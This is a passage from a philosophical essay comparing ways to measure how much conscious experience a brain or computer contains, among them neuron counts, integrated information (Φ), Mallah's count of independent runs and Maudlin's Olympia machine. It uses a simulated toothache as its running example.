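| One parameter per synapse | 35–350 million | 0.04–0.4% |
| Operations, at 100 tokens a second | 7 billion | 8% |
| Replacing each neuron | at most 180,000 | 0.0002% |

The highest figure in the table is almost 40,000 times the lowest. With Tomasik's power of 2/5, the highest weight is only about 70 times the lowest, but with a power of 2 it is 1.5 billion times the lowest.

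The result of converting by replacement depends on which part replaces which, though the method might seem the most principled because it compares what the parts can do. Copying a neuron takes many artificial units because a neuron responds to the timing and position of thousands of inputs. Copying an artificial unit might also take many neurons, because the unit does exact arithmetic and neurons are noisy. If it took ten neurons to copy each unit, the Llama model would be equivalent to 1.8 billion neurons, 10,000 times as many as before.

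The problem with Shriver's chain of five neurons also applies to all three conversions. Suppose a network has two layers, each of which multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of a million parameters, with no other step in between. An engineer can multiply the two tables in advance and use the result as a single layer. Apart from rounding, the new network gives the same output for every input, but it has half as many parameters, half as many artificial neurons and half as many operations per token, so by any of the three conversions it would contain half as much experience.

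## The view that experience scales with the complexity of causal structure

Counting neurons or operations doesn't measure how the parts of a system are connected. A thousand switches that each control only themselves can weigh as much, use as much energy and switch as often as a thousand switches wired into a network. Another group of measures is based on how the parts constrain one another, and by these measures only the network could contain much experience.

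The human brain gives this idea some support. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that the cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it don't complain of being less conscious. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum being wired as small modules that work largely independently, while the regions of the cortex specialise but also interact.

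The best-known theory of this kind is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Tononi starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified and specific, and looks for physical systems with matching features. The theory assigns each system a number called Φ (phi), which Tononi and Christof Koch describe as the quantity of experience.

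A neuron that could fire but stays silent still contributes to Φ, because it rules out some of the brain's possible past and future states. If a drug disables the same neuron, it is just as silent but contributes nothing. Tononi and Koch therefore expect that a nearly silent cortex could still have an experience, whereas a measure that counts operations would assign it almost no experience.

### What Φ measures in two switches

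Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* gives a simplified version of Φ that is easy to work out by hand. We divide a system into two parts, A and B. We hold B in its current state, set A at random, and measure how many bits of uncertainty this creates in B's next state. Then we do the same with A and B swapped and add the two results. Φ is the total for the division at which the parts affect each other least, with a correction for very unequal parts.

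Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's state at every step. If A is random, B's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true from B to A, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch copies its own state instead, the pair still makes two copies per step, but neither switch affects the other, so Φ is 0.

Now suppose each switch becomes 1 only if both are currently 1. When both are 1, changing either would change the other's next state, so Φ is again 2 bits. When both are 0, changing one makes no difference because the other is still 0, so Φ is 0 even though the wiring is the same.

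*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory, which has two stages. The first stage finds which units form a single conscious system. It measures how much a group of units constrains its own past and future states, and how much of this is lost when the group is cut at its weakest point. In the paper's example with three connected units, the first unit scores 0.06 alone, the first two score 0.17 together, and all three score 0.13. The first two therefore form the conscious system, and the third is left out because overlapping groups can't both be conscious.

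The second stage examines every subset of units within the selected system. It scores how far each subset constrains the system's possible causes and effects, and how these constraints overlap. Φ is the sum of these scores. The pattern of constraints determines what the experience is like, and Φ determines how much of it there is.

Φ is an awkward measure of the amount of experience. If an experience is identical to a pattern of constraints, two systems with exactly the same toothache presumably have the same pattern and therefore the same Φ. No system could then contain 0.3 of a toothache that feels just like a whole one, as Bostrom's unreliable computer might. Φ seems closer to a measure of how rich an experience is, and there could be more of the same experience only if more systems had it or it lasted longer.

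### Simulated brains

Tononi and Koch argue that a computer simulation of every neuron and synapse of someone with toothache would experience almost nothing, just as a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. Φ has to be calculated for the computer's physical parts, which are transistors, and each transistor connects directly to only a few others. Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into a great many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ.

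Of the three stylised machines, the brain would therefore have a high Φ, while the chip machine and the limit machine would have almost none if they are ordinary digital computers. They wouldn't contain a faint toothache either, because their tiny systems would have different patterns of constraints from the brain's, and so different experiences. A chip whose circuits physically copied the brain's network might approach a human level of consciousness.

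A system's Φ cannot be inferred from its behaviour. An engineer can replace any network that has feedback with one in which signals only travel forwards, and which produces approximately the same outputs for a limited number of steps. The replacement generally needs more units and connections, but its Φ is zero because later parts never affect earlier ones. On this view, someone whose brain was replaced in this way would still complain about a toothache but would not feel it.

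A functionalist would object that the simulated neurons constrain one another, since changing the stored state of one changes what happens to the next. Tononi and Koch call such relations virtual. But they also allow a unit to be much larger than the smallest physical part, and think that the relevant units in a brain are probably neurons rather than molecules. One could try treating all the memory cells that store one simulated neuron as a single unit. Under the theory, this grouping would count only if it gave a higher value of Φ than treating the transistors separately, and nobody has calculated Φ for a real computer either way.

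### Aaronson's grids

Aaronson objects that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. His first example multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, chosen so that every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs. DVD players do something similar to correct errors. The system's Φ is half of its information content, so with about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

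A real machine would have to use gates that each connect to only a few others, but this does little to limit Φ. Engineers can join simple gates into an *expander*, a sparse network that can't be divided into two large parts without cutting many wires. Its Φ can grow in proportion to the number of gates, even if they are all XOR gates, which only compare their inputs.

Tononi accepted the result in a 14-page reply, and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the Φ of such a grid is roughly the square root of the number of gates. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows of 1,000, so cutting it down the middle breaks 1,000 links. The same cut through a grid of a trillion gates would break a million links. Cutting a single row of gates in two breaks only one link, however long the row is, so its Φ stays tiny.

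Tononi argued that a theory of consciousness should fit the facts rather than common sense. He also tried to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less strange. When you stare at a blank wall, you are aware of countless locations and how they lie relative to one another. Tononi argued that something physical must specify those relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do so.

Aaronson replied that a rope also looks like an ordered series of locations, yet the theory gives almost no consciousness to a row of gates. He compared the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. Nobody would conclude that boiling water is cold, because "hot" partly means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Tononi also counts it as a success that the theory matches the common opinion that the cerebellum is unconscious, so common opinion about grids should be able to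 count against the theory.

This last reply is hard to answer, and it is a bigger problem for a measure of how much consciousness a system has than for a test of whether it has any. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, notes that a grid with ten times your brain's Φ would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. Because a grid can be any size, this ratio has no limit.

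Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend the theory by denying that a high Φ simply means more consciousness. An inactive grid would experience an empty, unchanging space, without even the passage of time. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing consciousness by several numbers, such as the average Φ, how much the contents vary over time and how complex the structure is. A huge inactive grid would score highly only on average Φ.

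If that is right, the grid poses little problem for calculating welfare, because an empty space is presumably neither pleasant nor unpleasant. But the defence gives up the single number that a measure of amount needs. It also has the odd consequence that a system frozen in a painful state would suffer no more in a year than in a second. Barrett and colleagues say that the grid would have one experience when someone assembled it and no more while it stayed inactive, and the same reasoning applies to the frozen system.

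### Units, time steps and missing values

Φ also depends on the grain of the description: which parts count as units, how long a time step lasts, and which differences count as different states. For example, if you look at the two switches that copy each other after every step, Φ is 2 bits. If you look only after every second step, each switch has returned to its earlier state, so the two seem unconnected and Φ is 0.

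The theory uses whichever grain gives the highest value, which here is 2 bits. This rule avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can make large-scale arrangements matter a great deal. Tononi and Koch imagine programming the computers on the Internet so that each is more or less likely to be switched on depending on how many others are on. The Internet could then have a high Φ if whole computers were the right units, but it almost certainly wouldn't if transistors were.

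Some grains, however, have no value to compare. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, found three gaps in the version of the theory current at the time. One was that it required a distance between states, which can be defined in several equally good ways. Albantakis and colleagues have since replaced that part of the formula with a measure that they argue is the only one that fits the theory's principles.

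The second gap is that the calculation starts by treating every possible state as equally likely. This works for a switch with two states, but the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously and has no exact upper or lower limit, so the probability can't be spread evenly across its possible values.

The third is that the present state has to determine the probabilities of the next one. Suppose a counter goes up or down by one at random, and the description records only whether it is above 100. At 101, the counter has an even chance of still being above 100 after the next step, and at any higher number it is certain to be. The description "above 100" therefore doesn't give a definite probability of staying above 100. We can't get one by averaging over all the numbers above 100 as if they were equally likely, because there are infinitely many of them.

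Φ is the highest value over every possible grain, so it is undefined if even one grain has no value. Brains have such grains at many scales, from the channels in a cell membrane to the electrical waves that doctors record from the scalp. In 2026 Barrett and colleagues concluded that the theory still gives no value for a brain, and that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. The brain-stimulation index that the theory inspired is a proxy for Φ and does not estimate it.

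This problem is more serious than the one facing description length, because a shortest program does exist once someone chooses a language, even if nobody can find it. A defender could restrict the search to well-behaved grains, but would have to explain why a fact about experience should depend on that restriction. Barrett and colleagues suggest rebuilding the theory around continuous fields, especially the electromagnetic field, though they don't know whether a revised formula is possible.

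### Preserved structure

A newer measure looks at how much a system achieves with the information it keeps. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines the "consciousness" of a system over a period T as

κ = W / I

where W is the work the system does on its surroundings and I is the internal information it preserves in recoverable form. Fagan applies the formula to three famous thought experiments in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026). There W is measured by the length of the system's successful replies.

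Suppose a machine can receive a million different questions and answers each in ten symbols. A lookup table has to store ten million symbols. If it answers 1,000 questions in a day, it produces 10,000 symbols, so κ is 10,000 divided by 10,000,000, or 0.001. A program that works out the same answers from 2,000 symbols of rules has a κ of 5. If the questions get one digit longer, there are ten times as many, and the table's κ falls to 0.0001, while the program's κ stays at 5 if the same rules still work.

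Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Fagan grants that the mill might perform well, but its performance alone doesn't establish a high κ. Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, mainly measures W. In Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions by following a rulebook. If the book is a giant lookup table with a separate reply for every question, κ is close to zero, although such a table did well when the only criterion was using the fewest operations. A compact set of reusable rules gives a much higher κ.

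Fagan calls κ "an operational and physical quantity rather than a phenomenological one", so it isn't meant to measure felt experience. It would also be a poor measure of the amount of experience. Someone lying still with a toothache does very little work on their surroundings, so they have a low κ however much the tooth hurts. Two identical machines do twice the work with twice the information, so together they have the same κ as one. In the first paper, I builds up as the system runs, so a steady machine has the same κ after two minutes as after one. In the second, I is a fixed store, so κ doubles over the same minute.

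### One huge machine or many small ones

Φ can be added across separate systems, though the theory doesn't require it. Tononi and Koch describe a network that has broken into five small systems, each with a Φ of 0.19. The small systems still interact weakly, and the network as a whole has a Φ of 0.03, but under the theory it has no experience of its own because the small systems score higher. Adding their five scores gives 0.95. By the same rule, two identical computers in sealed rooms would contain twice as much experience as one.

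Total Φ can change abruptly as systems are connected. Suppose two people have a Φ of 100 each, and a surgeon gradually links their brains. While the linked pair has a Φ of 99, there are two minds and the total is 200. Under Tononi and Koch's rule, a single new mind replaces both when the pair reaches 101, and the total falls to 101. Tononi and Koch also expect that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the halves of one brain, a tiny change would at some point split one mind into two. In Bostrom's example of the leaky sheet of insulation, however, a second experience appears gradually.

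Whether one huge machine beats many small ones depends on the wiring. Using Aaronson's growth rates, and ignoring constant factors, a million gates would score as follows:

| Wiring | One system of 1,000,000 gates | 100 systems of 10,000 gates, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | 100 |
| Square grid | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expander | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

On these figures, a large machine never has the advantage, but the current version of the theory could reverse that result because it adds up scores for subsets of units. Barrett and colleagues explain that in a simple row, each unbroken stretch of units contributes to the total, Φ. A row of ten has 55 such stretches, so two rows have 110, while a single row of 20 has 210. If every stretch contributed equally, joining the two rows would nearly double Φ, much as raising neuron counts to a power above one favours large brains.

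Large systems are at a disadvantage when their parts are unreliable. To decide which units belong together, Albantakis and colleagues start from the probability of a system's most predictable next state, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to chance. Suppose each unit in a ring copies its neighbour correctly 90% of the time. In a ring of ten, all the copies are correct 35% of the time, so the ring scores 0.35 × 8.5, or about 3 bits. A ring of 20 exceeds chance by a larger ratio, but all its copies are correct only 12% of the time, so it scores about 2 bits, less than either of two separate rings of ten.

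## The view that only the program and its independent runs count

The same conscious program can have a high Φ on a circuit that physically copies a brain and a Φ near zero on an ordinary chip. The other measures so far also depend on features of the machine besides its program. On the main rival view, the amount of experience depends only on what the program does, how many of its steps a machine carries out, and how many independent runs there are. A run is independent if altering any of the others would leave it unchanged. If one run of a minute of toothache comes to −240, then N independent runs come to −240 × N, whether the machines are made of Lego or of single atoms.

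### Why the hardware might not matter

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. To specify a functional organisation, you list the parts, each part's possible states, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on any input. What the parts are made of doesn't matter. The grain is fine enough if the organisation described at that grain determines how the system would behave.

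Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did, and suppose the final, all-silicon brain feels nothing. Your experience must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended it, and the surgeons could switch your consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron in and out. If it faded, there was a person halfway through the replacement whose experience was faint. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe complains of a throbbing headache and admires the bright red uniforms, but he feels only a twinge and sees pale pink. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he thinks the experience must stay the same throughout, though he admits that this isn't a proof.

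The principle doesn't guarantee that chips can be conscious. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if, under the laws of nature, only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation.

Bostrom notices a possibility that Chalmers leaves out. The amount of Joe's experience could shrink while his headache still throbs and the uniforms still look bright red to him. Joe would then be right about everything he reports. Bostrom thinks this possibility undermines one argument for Chalmers's principle but doesn't refute the principle itself.

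However, the gap is serious for a measure of amount. Chalmers's argument concerns what an experience is like, so someone who thinks that experience scales with mass or energy can accept all of it. A defender of the program view also can't object that nobody would notice the amount changing, because that view counts two independent runs as more experience than one, even though neither copy would notice the other.

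The better argument for the view is that it extends how people already count experiences. If two people have the same toothache, people don't assume that the heavier one is in more pain.

### Why two copies count as two

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same conscious states, but if someone killed the twin, Chalmers would survive. The organisation of a brain therefore doesn't determine which person it belongs to or how many such brains there are.

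Someone could accept Unification, the claim that copies add nothing, despite Bostrom's objections about pain and evidence. They might answer the objection about evidence by supposing that there are more possible ways to experience a reading of 2.7 kelvin for the background radiation than a reading of 3.1. Bostrom replies that the same difference would exist if the true temperature were 3.1, so no one could use it to work out which temperature was right.

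The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. Surgeons swap small matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you began as the brain on the left, no single swap seems to move you, yet you end up on the right. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that at every moment there are two working brains on the table, each with an experience.

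Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, adds that two copies who have always thought alike could start to differ tomorrow, and there would then clearly be two people. If each of them is the same person tomorrow as today, there must already be two today.

### Mallah's rule

Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, proposes that the measure of a conscious computation, meaning the quantity of conscious observation it produces, is the largest number of its independent implementations. He says that on ordinary computers this is typically proportional to the number of machines running the program and doesn't depend on the hardware.

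The word "independent" is essential because there are usually many ways to match a machine to a program. Suppose each switch in a computer can take any whole-number setting from −4 to 4, the program uses only the sign, and every switch is now at −2 or 2. The machine can be matched to the program using only settings of size 2, or sizes 1 and 2, or sizes 2 and 4, and so on. Eight such lists include 2, and each gives a correct match. If the settings ranged from −20 to 20, there would be 524,288. Mallah remarks that if all these matches counted separately, a being with large switches could demand as many votes as a whole population.

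All eight readings use the same switches, so one can't start in a different state from the others. Under one version of the test for independence that Mallah considers, implementations are independent if each could start in any of its states, whatever states the others start in. For example, a program that flips a single bit at every step could run on two wires. If the wires are separate, they can start in any of the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11, so there are two runs. If solder keeps them at the same voltage, they can start only in 00 or 11, so there is one run.

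Applied to a minute of toothache, the rule gives these results:

| Arrangement | Independent runs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, with thin or thick wires | 1 | −240 |
| The program running through an interpreter | 1 | −240 |
| Two computers in sealed rooms | 2 | −480 |
| Three processors that vote after every step | 1 | −240 |
| Three processors that vote once, at the end | 3 | −720 |

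The two voting machines do nearly the same number of operations and output the same complaint about the tooth. If the processors vote after every step, the other two immediately overrule any processor that starts in a different state, so it can't follow the program by itself. If they vote only at the end, each runs by itself for the whole minute. On this view, an engineer who switched from the first schedule to the second to save time would triple the pain. A defender can accept this, because the second machine is much like three computers in one box.

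A machine that interprets the toothache program also implements the interpreter's own computation. Mallah warns that if that computation is conscious only because it simulates the toothache program, counting both would count the same pain twice. Mallah therefore counts only a "fundamental conscious computation", one whose experience doesn't come merely from simulating another computation, so the interpreter and the program together count once. If a person could work through a conscious program in their head, both would count, because the person would be conscious anyway.

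This removes the factor of ten that the interpreter added to the operation count. It doesn't settle how much experience a program using bubblesort contains compared with one using merge sort, or how a mouse compares with a human. Mallah gives every implementation the same weight, and comparing different programs requires a further theory.

Repetition is also a problem for this view. Suppose a machine runs the same minute of toothache 60 times, returning to the same starting state each time. The first pass determines the second, so they can't start in different states, and they count as only one run under the independence test. Mallah is inclined to count repeats separately and thinks a rule for doing so would be easy to find. But he also considers that unavoidable repeats might not count, since they compute nothing new. In that case, the whole hour of toothache would be no worse than a single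 minute of it. Counting the steps as well as the runs avoids this result.

Shared hardware raises a similar question. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that clusters of chips often interweave the computations for many chatbot conversations. He finds it coherent to hold that a cluster could contain many minds, and also coherent to hold that it contains at most one. Mallah's test supports counting many minds if someone could change one conversation without affecting the rest.

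Mallah's rule might conflict with experiment, which is unusual for a measure of experience, but only if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Mallah wanted to explain probability in this interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. If two outcomes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each branch contains one run of the observer's mind, counting runs suggests even odds, but repeated measurements give 90 to 10. Mallah recovers the right odds by choosing a particular way to count infinitely many implementations, and he concedes some merit in the objection that he chose it for that purpose.

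### What it takes to run a program

Counting runs requires a definition of a run. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind. He divided the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, which are all distinct because the rock is never in the same total state twice. For a program that alternates between states A and B, he labelled the odd stages A and the even ones B, so that the rock goes through ABABABA. Relabelling the stages gives any other sequence. If such labelling were enough for a run, and only the program and its runs mattered, a rock would have any experience that a program of this kind can produce.

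Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a program also has rules for states that a particular run never reaches. If the program goes from state C to state D, a machine running it must reliably go from C to D if it is ever in C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. One can label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, but in the evening the rock would cool from those same temperatures, so it does not reliably follow the labelled sequence.

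Chalmers then shows that these conditions are too weak. Suppose a rock contains a clock, which steadily moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each setting of the dial begins a new series, and labelling enough of these series covers every program state that the actual run missed. The rock then meets the conditions for running any simple program without inputs.

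He solves this by describing a program's state as a list of many smaller states, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the machine. To fake such a program, every region would have to record the previous states of all the others. With only three regions, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. The records needed to fake a brain would become too large to fit in the universe within a fraction of a second.

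This condition excludes rocks and walls, but Chalmers admits that it may also exclude some real computers. A computer with virtual memory moves data around, so a part of the program doesn't stay in one physical region. Unless the condition is loosened, such a computer might not count as running the toothache program.

Recent work on neural networks shows how hard it is to loosen the conditions safely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. If you can translate a network's activity in any way before matching it to an algorithm, any network that solves a task and meets a few other requirements implements every algorithm for it that could fit. The translations are so contorted that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find them, even knowing that they existed. But to exclude them, we need a standard for which translations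 are natural, and we can't get one from facts about what would happen under intervention.

Anderson and Piccinini propose another restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they require each physical state to be exactly as informative about the computation's course as the state it stands for. The rock's temperature fails this test because it reveals whether the rock is at the first 0 or the second. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) ties implementation to how a system's mechanisms affect its later states when something disturbs them. These restrictions still allow a machine to run more than one program. Chalmers expects two minds in a computer that runs two suitable AI programs, and Shagrir argues that the available theories allow a single system to implement several complex programs at once, and so perhaps to have several minds.

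### Pruss's third mind

Pruss argues that functionalism gives the wrong number of minds when there are two people. He imagines a person's mind, A, made of many working parts, and an exact copy, A*, far away. He pairs each part of A with its twin in A* and treats the pair as one part. The pair is in a given state when both twins are in it, and counts as broken if they ever differ. Since they never do, the combined system, A**, goes through every step that A does. If anything with the right organisation is a mind, A** is a third mind. If A stops being a mind because it belongs to a larger one, then so does A*, and only one mind is left. With ten copies, applying the same construction to every group gives 1,023 minds.

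Pruss argues that two widely separated objects can make one part, because a silk thread could join each pair and because a computer may store a single number across several memory chips.

Mallah's rule handles this objection better. The states of A and A* together determine the state of A**, so the three starting states can't all be chosen independently. The largest independent set is A and A*, which gives a count of two, and ten copies count as ten. The drawback is that A** has the same organisation as A but adds no experience. The view is therefore incompatible with the claim that every system with the right organisation has an experience of its own.

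Another of Pruss's examples is harder for the rule to handle. A man called Black watches both copies and will blow them up if they ever differ, but they never do. Pruss uses Black to give A** a more convincing broken state, but Black also makes A and A* depend on each other, since altering one would now destroy both. Applied strictly, the independence test would find only one run, and so count one toothache instead of two, just because Black was watching.

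A defender could ask instead what each copy would do if left alone. But this would bring back the extra minds that the test was supposed to exclude, because either half of a thick wire would also carry the signal on its own. The underlying problem is that the count depends on events that never happen. Bishop rejects that kind of dependence in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin designed an imaginary machine to show what is wrong with it.

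### Runs that are partly independent

Pruss also replaces Black with a crowd in which each person watches one pair of parts. If some of them fall asleep, it is unclear how many must stay awake for the extra mind to exist. He thinks the extra mind can't exist to a degree, because a mind working through general relativity either thinks those thoughts or doesn't. One possible reply uses Bostrom's fractional amounts, since half a mind, in his sense, would still think all of those thoughts.

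But nobody has a formula for the fraction, and it seems to depend on the length of time considered. Suppose two computers run the toothache program at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and after each operation there is a one-in-a-million chance that the first overwrites the second's memory with its own. They are almost perfectly independent over a single operation, which would make nearly two toothaches. But they are hardly independent over a minute, because any difference between them would last only about a billionth of a second, so the count over that period would be little more than one.

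Bostrom's account of partly insulated circuits suggests that a separated stretch of computation adds experience only if it stays separate long enough to produce that experience by itself. If this takes a tenth of a second, the two computers contain little more than one toothache. If the chance of overwriting were instead one in 10²⁰ per operation, they would contain almost exactly two. Even the number of runs therefore depends on how much computation it takes to produce an experience, which nobody knows.

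## Which measures change when the hardware changes

Counting independent runs is meant to give the same amount of experience on any hardware. The table compares the other measures, starting from a digital computer that runs the toothache program once, in a minute, and changing one thing about it at a time. It shows the factor by which each change multiplies the toothache in the whole run.

| Change | Matter | Energy | Operations | Neurons | Causal structure | Independent runs |
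|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires and components twice as thick, same voltage | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock ten times slower, same energy per operation | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 10 | 1 or 10 | 1 |
| New chips that use a tenth of the energy | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpreter that needs ten times the instructions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 or 10 | unclear | 1 |
| Added parts that double the mass but never switch | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | unclear | usually 1 |
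| A second, separate machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here matter means mass multiplied by clock time, energy means heat released, operations means instructions executed, and causal structure means Φ. An ordinary computer's Φ is probably close to zero, so most of the factors for causal structure multiply a very small number.

Thick wires double the heat because they carry twice the current at the same voltage. Sawing a computer in half, as yttrium did, had the opposite effect. If an engineer thickened the wires but left the transistors alone, the heat would change by a factor that depends on the circuit. Φ stays the same as long as the same units still give its highest value, because each unit affects the others exactly as before.

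With a clock ten times slower, the run takes ten minutes. On the matter view, this produces ten times as much toothache, unless we measure time as the mind experiences it. Counting neurons involves the same choice if we convert parameters into neurons. If we convert operations instead, the machine has a tenth as many neuron-equivalents for ten times as long, so the amount of toothache stays the same. Tononi and Koch hold that experience flows at a single pace, the one at which Φ is highest, and that each experience in a brain lasts perhaps a hundred milliseconds. On the slow machine each would last ten times as long, but their theory doesn't determine whether that makes ten times as much experience or the same amount, more slowly.

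Anyone who measures experience by counting a program's runs has to accept that an experience, such as a toothache, could happen very slowly. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a computer that completes one cycle every 1,000 years and spends 999 of them in widely scattered pieces. It still runs the same program. Maudlin finds it odd that such a machine could have an experience, but he can't see how to turn the oddness into an objection.

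The row for new chips assumes that they have the same weight and wiring as the old ones. In practice, engineers often save energy by shrinking the transistors, which would also reduce the amount of matter.

With the interpreter, the machine executes ten times as many instructions at the same speed, so the run takes ten times as long and uses ten times the energy. The interpreter's effect on Φ is unclear. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer breaks up into many small parts whatever software it runs, so adding an interpreter shouldn't turn those parts into one large system. But Φ also depends on the state of each part, and the interpreter puts the transistors through different states.

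Idle parts are harder to classify. Yttrium wouldn't count a rock on top of the computer, but might count a spare circuit connected to it. Unused parameters count as neurons if storage matters, but not if activity does. Idle parts can change Φ by limiting what the system could do next. They can also change the number of runs, because a part that never moves can determine whether the machine would have responded correctly to other inputs.

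All six measures agree only about the second machine, and only if we add Φ across separate systems and, when raising neuron counts to a power, treat the machines as two minds. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) also counts two machines with the same organisation as two instances of a conscious process, just as two similar brains are not one person.

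The factors multiply when an engineer makes several changes. If the thick machine also has the slow clock and the interpreter, the toothache that began at −240 comes to −48,000 measured by matter, −4,800 by energy and −2,400 by operations, but stays at −240 by independent runs.

### A Lego computer and a nation of neurons

Tomasik's Lego Turing machine is an extreme version of the thick machine. Suppose the toothache program needs 6 × 10¹⁶ steps and a tape of 10¹⁴ symbols. If each symbol is a one-gram brick, the tape weighs 100 million tonnes. At one step a second, the minute of toothache takes 1.9 billion years. Now suppose an atomic machine goes through the same steps in a minute, weighs 3 kilograms and uses the limit machine's 0.003 watts. Measured by mass times clock time, the Lego machine contains about 3 × 10²⁵ times as much toothache as the atomic one. If each of its steps uses a tenth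 of a joule, it contains about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as much by the energy measure. If we count steps or independent runs, the two machines contain the same amount.

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers the argument that the Lego machine deserves more weight because someone could rearrange its atoms into at least millions of tiny computers. He replies that someone could also rearrange the universe into an enormous number of tiny creatures stubbing their toes, but this doesn't make one stubbed toe an astronomical disaster. His reply works against counting matter for what it could become, but it doesn't refute yttrium's argument, in which the two halves of the thick computer already carry the signals before anyone cuts it.

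Block's nation of people with radios is also a thick machine, but its parts have experiences of their own. A billion people at 60 kilograms each weigh about 40 billion times as much as a brain. At Dyson's 200 watts each, they use 10 billion times as much energy as a brain. So the nation would have billions of times as much toothache as one person if we simply measured it by matter or energy.

But the same matter already produces the citizens' experiences. If each kilogram can contribute only a fixed amount of experience, the nation's toothache adds nothing to the total. If a kilogram can count once for a citizen and again for the nation, the total depends on both the amount of matter and how many minds share it. Yttrium's argument doesn't settle which is right, because sawing a computer in half never makes one mind part of another.

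The neuron count depends on the level at which we count. If each person counts as one neuron, the nation has a billion neurons, about 1.2% of the number in a human brain. If we count the neurons inside the people, it has a billion brains' worth. Counting operations raises the same problem, since a radio message could count as one operation or as the vast number of operations in somebody's head that produced it.

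Tomasik thinks the nation would matter about as much as one human if it did roughly what one human brain does at the same speed, and that its citizens would matter separately. Mallah's rule gives the same result, counting one run for the nation and one for each citizen.

Under integrated information theory, the nation and its citizens can't all be conscious, because they overlap. As long as each citizen's Φ is higher than the nation's, which seems likely when only radios connect them, the nation feels nothing. Kanai and Ma leave open whether experience can exist at several levels at once. They expect many such strange systems to lack the right internal organisation, perhaps because too little happens in them at a time. But they don't think strangeness is a reason to deny that a system with the right organisation is conscious.

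### How to build Olympia

A sparse machine does very little during a particular run. Maudlin designed Olympia to be the least active machine that could be conscious if running the right program were enough.

He starts with an ordinary machine called Klara, which runs a conscious program. Klara can be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system. Her tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. Suppose that with a particular pattern on the tape, Klara goes through N steps and has a toothache.

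Maudlin builds Olympia in stages:

1. He works out which trough Klara visits at each step and rearranges the troughs so that she visits them from left to right. If she returns to a trough, he puts another one at the later position and connects the two with a pipe, so that their water levels always match.
2. He replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row. A hose on the arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, and the arm knocks open the drains of those she would have emptied. The arm changes the tape exactly as Klara did, but it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs.
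3. He puts a float in each trough, latched at the level the water will have when the arm arrives. He then adds N + 2 copies of Klara. A block of wood jams the gears of each copy, holding it in the state that Klara would be in at a particular step. Chains connect the blocks to the floats. The last copy waits to take over when the arm reaches the end.

If the arm reaches a trough with the wrong water level, the float moves and pulls out a block. This starts the copy of Klara at that trough, and another chain stops the arm. Olympia therefore does what Klara would have done for any pattern of troughs, so it is running Klara's program.

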